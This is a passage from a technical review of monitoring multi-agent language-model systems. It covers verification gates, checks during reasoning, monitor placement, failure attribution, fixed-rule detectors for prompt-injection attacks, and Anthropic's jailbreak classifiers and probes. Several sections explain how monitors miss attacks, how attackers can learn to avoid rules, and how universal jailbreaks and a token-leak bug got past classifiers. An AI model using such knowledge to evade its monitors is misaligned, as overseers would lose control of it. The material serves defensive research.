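The results also depend on the reference data. In the first experiment, the program had FinanceBench's answers, the supporting passages and the Researcher's output from before the script altered it. It could therefore find false figures largely by comparing the altered output with the original, which a deployed system would not have. The paper mentions only "reference values" and a 2% tolerance for the gates, so it is unclear whether they also had the unaltered output. A deployed gate could check figures against the filing, but it would have to find the right line, year and unit itself.

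### Three gates that miss the same figures

The first gate caught 75.4% of the false figures, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. To predict how many would escape all three, the paper multiplies the shares that each gate missed:

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106.$$

The predicted 10.6% should be compared with the share of figures that no gate caught. Together the gates caught 76.9%, so 23.1% escaped, more than twice the prediction. The paper instead uses the 16.2% that reached the final report, but that share also depends on whether the Writer uses a figure that escaped and whether an agent keeps one that a gate flagged.

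The multiplication would be correct if each gate's misses were independent of the others'. The first gate missed 85 figures. At their overall rates, the later gates would have caught about 48 of these, but they caught only 5. All three gates used the same matching method, so they could fail for the same reason. The paper attributes missed figures to rounding, unit conversion and changes of format, such as "71.2B" for "71.2 billion". Another copy of the same program will probably miss the same figures. A different kind of check at the second hand-off, such as one that recalculates the Analyst's ratios from the filing, might have caught more.

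The third gate's rate is low partly because prose makes false figures harder to match, but the gate also had far fewer left to find. The gates' rates appear to be shares of all 346 figures, including those already gone from the text. In the version with gates, 70.2% of the false figures were still in the Analyst's output and 24.6% in the Writer's. If each gate flagged only figures that were still there, the second caught about 74% of them and the third about 43%, compared with 78% for the first.

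The later gates may have helped even though they found little new. The first gate flagged three quarters of the false figures, yet most of them were still in the Analyst's output. The share still present fell from 70.2% to 24.6% after the second gate, compared with a fall from 92.2% to 65.9% over the same step in the unchecked version. Repeating a correction that the Analyst had ignored probably helped. Singh and Pawar conclude that the first gate is worth more than the other two combined, but they never ran it alone, and their data support the conclusion only for finding false figures, not removing them.

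### Where errors are recognizable and where they do harm

Ro and colleagues put their first gate on the last step, while Singh and Pawar would put theirs at the first hand-off. The findings are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Ro and colleagues injected faults at each step in turn and measured the damage to the final answer. Singh and Pawar injected faults after one step and measured how long the faults remained recognizable.

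A placement needs both measurements. Keep $p_i$ and $c_i$ from the expected-loss formula, applied to steps instead of layers, and let $d_{ij}$ be the share of step $i$'s errors that a gate after step $j$ catches. If catching an error prevents its whole cost, a single gate after step $j$ saves

$$\text{saving}_j = \sum_{i \le j} p_i \, c_i \, d_{ij}.$$

Sherlock's damage score estimates $c_i$, and the detection rates in the financial reports estimate $d_{1j}$. The sum includes every step before the gate, so a late gate can prevent more damage than an early one even though it is worse at detecting errors made many steps earlier.

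Suppose GPT-4o's detection rates depend only on how many hand-offs an error has passed through, so that a gate catches 72.0% of fresh errors, 60.4% after one hand-off, 53.2% after two and 50.9% after three. If the Researcher causes all the loss, a gate directly after it prevents 72% of the loss and a gate at the end prevents 51%. If the four agents cause equal shares, the gate after the Researcher prevents only 18% and the gate at the end prevents 59%.

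The early gate is better only if the Researcher causes more than about 75% of the total loss, assuming the other three agents cause equal shares of the rest. This also assumes that a late correction takes no more effort than an early one. It usually takes more, because several agents may have to redo their work.

A developer can also try to stop errors from becoming harder to recognize. If agents pass each figure in a field separate from the prose, with a reference to its source, a check at the end can still look it up. Singh and Pawar mention such structured hand-offs as an alternative to gates but did not test them.

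### Correcting errors while a model reasons

The same choice arises within a single model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison. One version of the system checked the reasoning as the model wrote it. The other checked only the final answer, but could reject it and let the model try again. Both used the same checking programs and had the same limit of four attempts.

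| Task | Checks on the answer only | Checks during reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Questions about maps | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| Writing code | 64.0% | 76.5% |

Checking early still helped by 9 to 12.5 percentage points when the end check could act on what it found. These tasks suit early checks because the rules of a maze are enough to tell whether a move is legal, without a record of the right answer.

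At regular intervals, a copy of the model reads the reasoning so far and extracts something a program can check, such as the moves made in the maze, while the original model keeps writing. If the check fails, the system discards everything after the point where the copy branched off, adds an explanation of the error and lets the model continue from there. Tool calls that write data, however, must wait for their check, a rule that Sherlock lacks.

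Running a copy of the model takes time on the graphics processors. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that avoids this for mathematics. The program picks out equations as the model writes them, skips definitions and conditions that the model still has to solve, and sends the rest to computer algebra software, which substitutes numbers for the variables and compares the two sides. Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

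When the sides differ, the program deletes whatever follows the faulty step and adds a note that the step is wrong, often with the two conflicting values. It does not supply the correct step. The model gets at most three such notes per problem.

Elimelech and colleagues tested three models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each:

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers with at least one correction |
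|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

The models wrote only 6 to 7% more text, and a rollback discarded only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens (word fragments) on average. Accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 percentage points among answers that the checker flagged. Accuracy hardly changed among the other answers, which suggests that the corrections caused the improvement. The study compared these checks with no checks, so its results don't show how much of the gain a check at the end could have achieved.

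The gains are modest partly because the checker detects only local mistakes. It can detect a wrong sign, but not a misread question or a correct calculation from a false premise. Depending on the model, it found a violation in 22 to 72% of the answers that were wrong without checks. Of these, 21 to 51% became correct when the checker intervened. Qwen3 30B improved most on problems that it had solved in only some attempts.

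Many flagged steps would not have led to a wrong answer. Without checks, Qwen3 30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong, but the same detection rule flagged more than half of its answers. At least 15% of the answers therefore contained a flagged step but were still correct. Some of these flags may have been false alarms, since the checker ignores the assumptions in the problem. Others were probably errors that the model later corrected or abandoned.

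Abandoned errors are common. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traced which steps each final answer depended on across three reasoning models, and found that 79.6% of the wrong steps played no part in the final answer. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was correct anyway, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. Language models did most of the labelling, so the exact shares are uncertain. When a model explicitly corrected a step soon after writing it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%.

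Interrupting at every recognizable error means correcting many errors that would have done no damage. This is acceptable when a check takes 25 milliseconds and a correction adds a few extra lines. If each alarm stops the workflow or goes to a staff member, a developer should first check the steps that the final answer depends on.

### The cost of false alarms

Bhat and colleagues also give a simple model of when checks during reasoning do more harm than good. At each step, sound reasoning goes wrong with probability $\delta$, and faulty reasoning recovers by itself with probability $\gamma$. In the long run, the reasoning is sound at a fraction $\gamma/(\gamma+\delta)$ of steps, which is 67% when $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.10$.

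Checks change both probabilities. If $a$ is the chance that sound reasoning stays sound and $b$ the chance that faulty reasoning recovers, the share becomes

$$\frac{b}{b + 1 - a}.$$

Suppose the checks catch 80% of faulty states and the feedback repairs 60% of those. The chance that a faulty state becomes sound is then $b = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.50$. Without false alarms, the chance that a sound state stays sound, $a$, remains 0.95, and the reasoning is sound 91% of the time. But if the checks also flag 40% of sound states, and 40% of those stay sound after the misleading feedback, $a$ falls to 0.73. The reasoning is then sound 65% of the time, slightly less than with no checks.

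At the hand-offs in the financial reports, only one of the gates' 266 interventions was a false alarm that rejected a correct value. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, had a very different result when she tested a commercial product from her own company in 522 trials across six simulated workflows, including invoicing and hospital triage. The product's gates compare each hand-off with written rules, such as the largest discount a contract allows, and can halt the workflow.

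Of the 94 halts that Elina reviewed by hand, 35 were false alarms caused by faults in the checking software and its configuration. When she counted halts without a verified defect as failed work, the version with gates scored below the version without them in four of the six workflows. The first version of her paper had reported gains in all six, partly because its scoring gave full marks to any early halt in three of them.

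The consequences of an alarm also differed. The gates in the financial reports attached a correction and let the next agent continue, so a false alarm could spoil one number. If a gate halts the workflow, a false alarm loses the whole task, so the gate needs a much lower false-alarm rate to be worth having at every hand-off.

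## AgentSoV: choosing which outputs to observe

The second and third gates in the financial reports found almost nothing that the first had missed, but Singh and Pawar could measure this only after running all three. A developer on a limited budget needs to know about such overlap before choosing which outputs to monitor. In *AgentSoV*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate this overlap from recorded runs. They model how a fault at one step shows up in later outputs, then select the few outputs that best reveal where faults began.

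AgentSoV adapts Stream of Variation, a model from multistage manufacturing. On an assembly line, the effect of a badly set clamp at one station may become visible only several stations later, when a door doesn't fit. Engineers use the model to work out how a deviation passes from station to station and where to put sensors to trace it to its source.

### How a fault travels

In the paper's example, a group of agents must find which two countries in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, have the capitals furthest apart. An orchestrator (an agent that plans and assigns the work) asks a web searcher for evidence and passes the result to a coder, which works out the answer. The searcher wrongly returns Jakarta and Bangkok, and the coder bases its answer on that result.

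AgentSoV groups the messages into three stages: retrieval, reasoning and final response. It describes each stage $k$ with four lists of numbers:

- $u_k$ is the information that the stage receives.
- $x_k$ is the state, which describes how the work stands at that stage, including any deviation it has inherited. Nobody observes it directly.
- $z_k$ is a disturbance, which is zero unless something goes wrong at that stage.
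- $y_k$ is what a monitor can measure from the stage's output.

Two equations connect them, the state equation and the observation equation:

$$x_k = F_k x_{k-1} + H_k z_k + B_k u_k + w_k,$$

$$y_k = C_k x_k + v_k.$$

The state combines what carries over from the previous stage, any new fault, the effect of new information and random variation $w_k$. The measurement shows part of this state, with noise $v_k$. The matrix $F_k$ determines how much of an earlier fault survives, so a stage that checks and corrects facts would have small entries in $F_k$.

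Zhang and colleagues give illustrative numbers for a state with three parts: retrieval, reasoning and verification. A retrieval fault of size 1 enters as $(1, 0.3, 0.2)$, and $F_2$ turns this into $(0.9, 0.45, 0.32)$ by the coder's stage. A reasoning fault of size 1 that starts with the coder is $(0, 1, 0)$. A monitor that reads all three parts can distinguish the two faults, because only the retrieval fault changes the first part. A monitor that reads only the reasoning part gets 0.45 for the retrieval fault and 1 for the reasoning fault, so a retrieval fault of size 2.2 would look like a reasoning fault of size 1.

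The effect of a fault on a later output is the fault's signature multiplied by its size. For a retrieval fault (stage 1) that a monitor observes in the final response (stage 3), the signature is

$$G_{3,1} = C_3 F_3 F_2 H_1 .$$

From right to left, the fault enters through $H_1$, passes through the reasoning and final-response stages, and becomes visible through $C_3$. A longer workflow has one more $F$ for each extra stage in between. To find the source of a failure, AgentSoV first predicts every output of a normal run. It then looks for the smallest set of faults whose signatures explain the differences between the predicted and actual outputs. A fault at the coder's stage cannot explain an odd result from the searcher, because the searcher ran first.

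### Redundant outputs

Suppose a monitor reduces each output to a single number, and these numbers are equally noisy. The searcher's number changes by 1 for a retrieval fault of size 1 and doesn't change for a reasoning fault. The coder's number changes by 0.45 for a retrieval fault of size 1 and by 1 for a reasoning fault of the same size. If the final response repeats the coder's conclusion, its number changes by the same amounts as the coder's.

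Observing the coder and the final response then gives two readings of the same sum, 0.45 times the retrieval fault plus the reasoning fault. Averaging the readings reduces noise but can't separate the two faults, however many readings are added. To separate them, it works to observe the searcher and the coder, because only the retrieval fault affects the searcher's output.

AgentSoV builds this into a standard rule from experimental design. From all sets $\mathcal{S}$ of at most $b$ outputs, it chooses

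$$\mathcal{S}^\star = \arg\max_{|\mathcal{S}| \le b} \log\det\Bigl(\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{I}_\ell + \eta I\Bigr).$$

The matrix $\mathcal{I}_\ell$ measures how much output $\ell$ reveals about each possible fault, compared with how much that output varies in normal runs. The constant $\eta$, set to $10^{-6}$, only keeps the determinant above zero. In the example, leaving out $\eta$ and setting the noise variance to 1, the coder and the final response give the first determinant below, and the searcher and the coder give the second:

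$$\det\begin{pmatrix}0.405 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 2\end{pmatrix}=0, \qquad \det\begin{pmatrix}1.2025 & 0.45\\ 0.45 & 1\end{pmatrix}=1.$$

The determinant is large only when the chosen outputs together carry information about every fault, so the rule ranks an output that gives the first information about a new kind of fault above one that adds information about a kind already covered. Comparing every possible set takes too long as the number of outputs grows, so the usual shortcut is a greedy method that adds one output at a time. Its guarantees are discussed with the water-network sensors.

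The rule leaves out $p_i$ and $c_i$, the probability and cost of each failure. Weighting the faults by importance would not fix this, because it multiplies the determinant by the same factor for every placement that can distinguish all the faults. A shop that cares far more about wrong refunds than about clumsy replies would need a different rule.

Adding up the matrices also assumes that the measurement errors of different outputs are independent. If the same language model judges two outputs, it may make the same errors on both, as Yang found with stacked judges. The rule can therefore detect when two outputs reveal the same thing, but not when their monitors tend to make the same errors.

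### What happened with fewer outputs

Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on recorded runs from three kinds of system. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) data included 164 runs of a single assistant that calls tools over several turns, and 103 of these had a failure. There were 94 runs from Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator and specialist agents, and 54 of these had a failure. In AEGIS, five agents make ten calls, and each call can draw on several earlier ones. Its test set has 156 runs with injected faults.

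For BFCL, the measurements are simple quantities such as the number of failed tool calls. For the other two, a small language model turns each text into a vector, which the framework then compresses. A reply with one wrong city may produce almost the same vector as the correct reply.

On Magentic-One, observing 10% of the stages located faults as accurately as observing all of them, while BFCL required much broader coverage. Random guessing finds the right step in Magentic-One 13.6% of the time, which suggests that a typical run has about seven candidate steps. Observing 10% of the stages therefore probably means observing a single output in most runs.

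Zhang and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, but another of their results weakens that explanation. They used the model to predict how much a failing stage's output would change without an earlier input. The predicted change averaged 0.40 for the input just before that stage and only 0.13 for the input four stages earlier. Faults travel through the same matrices $F_k$, so a single output should reveal little about distant stages.

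Failures may instead tend to occur at similar positions. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that always blaming the fourth turn was right for 25.8% of failures. Zhang and colleagues do not describe a fixed-position baseline like this one, or a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen outputs, so it is unclear whether the log-determinant rule chose well on Magentic-One or almost any output would have worked.

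AgentSoV also tests hiding the outputs of one agent at a time. Hiding the web searcher reduced accuracy most on Magentic-One, and hiding Agent 4 reduced it most on AEGIS. But hiding Agent 1 or Agent 5 on AEGIS improved accuracy. The log-determinant rule cannot predict this, because an extra output never lowers its score. The fitted model is probably wrong about how these two agents' outputs vary in normal runs, since a useless output would do no harm if the model were right. A developer should therefore repeat the hiding test on failures whose source is known before trusting the score.

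### Finding the source afterwards

Identifying the step that caused a failure, known as failure attribution, remains difficult even with every output available:

| Method | BFCL, exact step | BFCL, in top three | Magentic-One, exact step | Magentic-One, in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 11.7% | 35.2% | 13.6% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.5 reading the whole run | 16.5% | 58.3% | 31.5% | 51.6% |
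| AgentSoV, nothing carried over ($F = 0$) | 27.6% | 46.0% | 35.9% | 52.6% |
| AgentSoV | 37.5% | 62.5% | 39.3% | 54.1% |

Of the three ways of prompting GPT-5.5, having it read the whole run at once worked best. AgentSoV beats that method by a wide margin on BFCL, but by only about four of the 54 failed runs on Magentic-One. With three guesses allowed, the lead shrinks to 4.2 percentage points on BFCL and 2.5 on Magentic-One. Modelling how faults spread added 9.9 points on BFCL and 3.4 on Magentic-One. On AEGIS, it raised the share of runs in which AgentSoV identified exactly the right set of faulty agents only from 46.7% to 46.8%.

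The comparison may also be unfair to GPT-5.5. The BFCL and Magentic-One runs come from the benchmark in *AgentHallu*, which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed to be hard. They had four language models judge each run and removed the runs on which all four fully agreed. This probably removed many runs that a prompted model would judge correctly.

Part of the difficulty is that a failure may not have a single responsible step. The human annotators of AgentHallu initially agreed on the responsible step in only 77.9% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed run often contains several related errors, with earlier ones making later ones more likely. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several defensible explanations, so a benchmark that accepts only one will understate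 how well language models attribute failures.

Newer methods score higher. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps through that map. It found the exact faulty step in 52.7% of cases on Who&When, a standard set of 184 failed runs, and in 80.3% on 300 text runs from that set's successor, Who&When Pro.

The errors in Who&When Pro are injected, however, and injection can leave traces. In one of the benchmark's systems, Xu and Gao found that the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs, so a program could find the fault just by checking where the reasoning stopped. In a benchmark with both injected and natural errors, a classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. A developer who tests monitors by fault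 injection should expect worse results on real failures.

What a monitor records may matter more than how many stages it covers. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, showed five language models the same 312 synthetic runs at different levels of detail. With the full record, the models found the step where the fault began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. With only the fields that common monitoring standards cover, they detected nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time.

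The drop partly reflects the design, which paired every fault with another that began elsewhere but produced the same symptom. Even so, a team can have reliable alarms and almost no way to trace an alarm to its cause. Recording each agent's inputs also helps. In an example from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the responsible step was ambiguous from the agents' outputs alone but much clearer when their inputs were included.

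### How far to roll back

A rollback has to reach a restore point before the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. If it stops short, the error remains, and if it goes back too far, it repeats correct work. AgentSoV identifies the wrong step about 60% of the time, so rolling back a few steps further is safer than returning to just before the step it identifies. Deng and colleagues report that their method came within three steps of the error in 71.7% of cases. A plain prompt to the same model found the exact step only 17.9% of the time, but came within three steps in 68.5% of cases.

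Suppose a ten-step run fails and the method names step 7. If the first rerun still contains the fault, the developer starts again from the beginning. Using the accuracy figures as the chance that the first rerun succeeds, the expected number of steps to rerun is:

| First rerun starts at | Steps in first rerun | Expected total, DeFA | Expected total, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 7 | 4 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
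| Step 4 | 7 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| Step 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Going back only to the named step saves work with the better method, but with the plain prompt, starting over takes slightly less work than either alternative. These totals are a little too high for the partial rollbacks, because those also work when the method names a step that is too early. The totals are too low if a rerun can fail for new reasons. Closely spaced restore points therefore save little work when nobody can tell which one precedes the fault.

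Another option is to try several repairs. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) tested this on 60 failed runs of an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. When a language model located one faulty step and proposed the repair, the net gain was 0.32, using six trial reruns per failure. Replaying a range of candidate repairs and keeping the best raised the net gain to between 0.52 and 0.69, using 17 to 21 reruns. Trying several repairs is practical only if reruns have no side effects, so the refund assistant would need a simulated payment tool.

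### From diagnosis to prevention

AgentSoV needs no language model to analyse the BFCL runs and takes about 0.02 seconds per run, compared with 2.7 seconds for the fastest GPT-5.5 method. It would be fast enough to use while agents are working, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only on completed runs, where the outputs after a fault help to locate it. Judging an unfinished run is harder. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' *CatchBench* (2026), the best early-warning scores were 0.645 for tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and 0.818 for coding tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

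The placement rule also does not account for detection delay. It rates an output by what it reveals about the source, even if that output appears after the refund has left the account. To prevent losses, a developer could apply the rule only to outputs that exist before the first irreversible action.

Fitting the model requires runs known to be free of faults. There were 61 of these for BFCL and 40 for Magentic-One, but a new workflow has none. If a faulty run is included by mistake, the model is fitted to the fault as if it were normal behavior. The equations are also linear, so they assume that a stage passes on the same share of a fault whatever its size, which isn't true of a reviewer that corrects glaring errors and overlooks small ones.

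Zhang and colleagues note that no benchmark tests where to place monitors on a limited budget, and none seems to have appeared since. Of the closest benchmarks, TelemetrySuffBench varies which fields the models see, and CatchBench varies whether a method works before, during or after the run. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors that differ in what they read, how often they check and how they score it. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) covers how to choose which tests to run on a fixed budget. A benchmark for placement would have to apply several placements to the same runs, each with the same budget, and count the losses that each prevented.

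## Fixed rules and tiered classifiers against misuse

AgentSoV uses past failures to decide where to look for the next one, and many security monitors use past attacks similarly. Attacks are harder to predict than accidents because they vary from model to model and an attacker can change them on purpose. Two designs show how much this difficulty matters. One applies eight fixed rules to the order of an agent's actions. The other, from the AI company Anthropic, screens every conversation with a check that uses little compute and passes the suspicious ones to a check that uses more.

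### Eight rules tried on eight models

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, tested rules that each specify a trigger and a forbidden follow-up action. If the action comes within five tool calls of the trigger, the monitor raises an alarm or stops the agent. A rule for the refund assistant might forbid it from changing a customer's bank details soon after reading a message from outside the shop. Such rules take almost no computing power to run, and staff can see exactly why an alarm went off.

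Zhang extracted eight rules from 847 attack runs against GPT-4o mini. The runs used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking and office tasks in which attackers use outside text to try to take control of an agent. Zhang then ran the same attacks against eight models without changing the rules and measured recall, the share of attacks the monitor caught.

| Model | Recall | Entropy of attack patterns | Stated ceiling for eight rules |
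|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 75% | 0.19 bits | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 0.24 bits | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 0.31 bits | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.38 bits | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 0.72 bits | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 0.89 bits | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 13% | 2.64 bits | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 2.81 bits | 27% |

The rules did slightly better on DeepSeek Chat than on the model they came from. A developer who tested them on only those two models would have had no warning of the result on Gemini. False alarms also reduced recall. Zhang switched off two of the eight rules because they flagged more than 5% of harmless tasks, which reduced coverage by an estimated 20 to 28 percentage points.

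### How much a set of narrow rules can catch

The study's main theorem explains part of the variation. Sort the attacks into patterns, each a particular trigger followed by a particular forbidden step, and let $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$ be the shares of attacks that follow them. If each rule catches one pattern, the recall $R$ of $n$ rules is at most

$$R \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n .$$

Suppose three patterns account for 40%, 25% and 15% of attacks, and twenty others for 1% each. Three rules can catch up to 80% of attacks. A fourth adds only one percentage point, along with its own false alarms. More attack data would help the developer choose the right patterns, but three rules still couldn't catch more than 80%.

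The ceiling applies only to rules as narrow as the patterns. A rule that requires approval for every change of bank details would catch every pattern that ends in such a change, but it would also delay many honest customers. When attacks reach the same harmful action by many routes, requiring approval for that action may still be a better use of effort than writing more rules for the individual routes.

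Zhang goes further and ties recall to entropy, a measure of how widely the attacks are spread over patterns:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when every attack follows the same pattern, and $\log_2 m$ when attacks are spread evenly over $m$ patterns. According to a corollary in the paper, if $H$ is at least $\log_2(n+1)$, then $n$ rules catch at most $n/(n+1)$ of attacks. A single rule would therefore catch at most half of attacks when the entropy is 1 bit or more.

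The corollary is false. Suppose 90% of attacks follow one pattern and the other 10% are spread evenly over 1,024 patterns. The entropy is

$$H = 0.9\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9} + 0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1} + 0.1\log_2 1024 \approx 0.47 + 1.00 = 1.47,$$

yet one rule catches 90%. A long tail of rare patterns raises the entropy without taking anything from the common one. The opposite inference does work. The commonest pattern always accounts for at least $2^{-H}$ of attacks, so at 0.24 bits a single rule could catch at least 85%. Low entropy is good news for fixed rules, but high entropy alone is not bad news.

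For eight rules, the corollary's threshold is $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. Every model in the table is below that, so the error does not affect the reported results. But it undermines the test Zhang recommends before deployment, which is to collect 50 attacks and estimate their entropy, then use fixed rules if it is below 0.5 bits and avoid them if it is above 2.

If one pattern accounted for 80% of attacks and a hundred others shared the rest equally, the entropy would be 2.05 bits, and rules would fail the test even though one rule could catch 80% of attacks. An estimate from 50 attacks would probably come out near 1.4 bits, because a sample that small would contain only about ten of the rare patterns. The developer needs to know the most common pattern's share of attacks, and can estimate it directly from the same sample.

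### Problems with the pattern counts

Zhang took the patterns only from attacks that the monitor had missed, so the patterns' shares don't describe all attacks and can't set a ceiling on overall recall. On GPT-4o mini, one pattern accounts for about 96% of the attacks in the analysis. If these are the missed attacks, adding a rule for that pattern could have raised recall from 69% to about 99%, unless it caused too many false alarms. This selection may also explain part of the link between entropy and recall, since a monitor that misses more attacks leaves a larger and probably more varied collection to analyse.

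The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are also inconsistent. Of its 135 missed attacks, 54 fall into seven groups of six to nine, and the other 81 resemble no other attack. The reported 2.81 bits is the entropy of seven equal groups, which seven rules could cover completely. If each of the 81 counts as its own pattern, the entropy is about 5.9 bits, and the eight most common patterns account for 55 of the 135 attacks, or 41%, instead of the stated 27%.

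The monitor's recall was only 6%, far below even the lower ceiling. Recall did not improve when Zhang derived new rules from Gemini's own attacks. Eight well-chosen rules should have caught more than 6%, so something besides the ceiling must have held recall down, possibly the limit on false alarms.

Across the eight models, entropy and recall have a correlation of −0.87, which is strong, but the sample is very small and both models with recall below 20% belong to the Gemini family. The steep fall in recall matters more to a developer than its explanation. A team that changes the model behind an agent needs to test its rules again. It also has to expect attackers to learn the rules and avoid them, which randomised placement can make harder.

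### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's design addresses a different kind of misuse, in which people try to get a chatbot to explain how to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models learn in training to refuse such requests, but prompts known as jailbreaks can get around the refusal. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field, so someone without expertise could use it to get help with every step of a process.

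In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. They used a language model to write many example questions and answers on both kinds of topic, then trained two classifiers to tell permitted content from forbidden. One classifier checks the user's message, and the other scores the chatbot's reply after every token and can stop it partway. To cover a new danger, developers can change the list and generate new examples before anyone has recorded an attack.

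The team tested two versions in different ways, and the results here apply only to the prototype. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of it, and 183 active red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

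The later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. This version blocked over 95% of automated attacks of kinds held out from its training, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. The red-teamers never attacked it, and Sharma and colleagues warn that results on their old attacks may not represent its strength.

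Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a harder test, a public trial in February 2025. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a chatbot whose classifiers covered chemical weapons. The chatbot held out for five days before four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The trial was easier for attackers than a real attack would be, because they learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer counted, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the trial.

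One apparent success in the earlier red-teaming came from a deployment error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Developers therefore have to test the mechanism that stops a reply as well as the classifier that flags it.

### The successor's two stages

The 2025 classifiers checked messages and replies separately, and some attacks looked harmless when the message or reply was checked alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the pair with one larger classifier that checks the reply together with the message. This increased the compute needed for the checks by 50%. They then added an initial screen that uses less compute, so the larger classifier checks only what the screen flags.

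The first version of the screen was a language model about a third the size of the full classifier. It sent about 10% of traffic on to the full classifier, and because it had to read all traffic, it accounted for about 77% of the system's computation. The final version uses a probe, a small formula that computes a score from the chatbot's internal calculations. If the score is high enough, a separate language model also reads the exchange, and the decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores.

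| System | Cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

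The cost column compares the checks with each other, not with the cost of running the chatbot. If the earlier checks added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot, checks that cost 3.5% as much would add about 0.8%. Anthropic gives a figure of roughly 1%.

Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals that was measured in 5,000 conversations in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues found a refusal rate of only 0.073% for their own version of the earlier design, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. Its 0.050% rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025.

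The evidence for the security gains rests on very few serious vulnerabilities. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five questions. The final system had one in 198,000 queries. At the earlier design's rate, the expected number in that many queries would have been 3.7, and there would have been about a 12% chance of seeing one or none if vulnerabilities occurred independently. At the rate of the system with two language models, the expected number would have been 1.7, so finding one is unremarkable. The systems also protected different chatbots, and the questions and rewards changed during the work.

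Red-teamers still found no universal jailbreak of the final system in 1,736 hours, though it used a small fraction of the compute previously needed. But such results depend on who does the testing. The bounty programme also found no fully universal jailbreak of the system with two language models, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Reading the model's internal state

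As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for harmfulness. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the probe uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

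A probe for live use has to score a reply before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest, so it could learn to score the opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training so that a single odd word would not set off an alarm.

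In tests on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, the probe did almost as well as the larger language-model classifier. Combining them worked better than using either alone or combining two language models. The probe's scores also agreed less with the language model's than the two language models' scores did with each other. This fits Yang's finding that combining text patterns with a judge worked better than combining two judges.

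Google DeepMind had to solve another problem before it could use probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained them to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones, and training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. How a probe combines its scores for individual tokens made an enormous difference:

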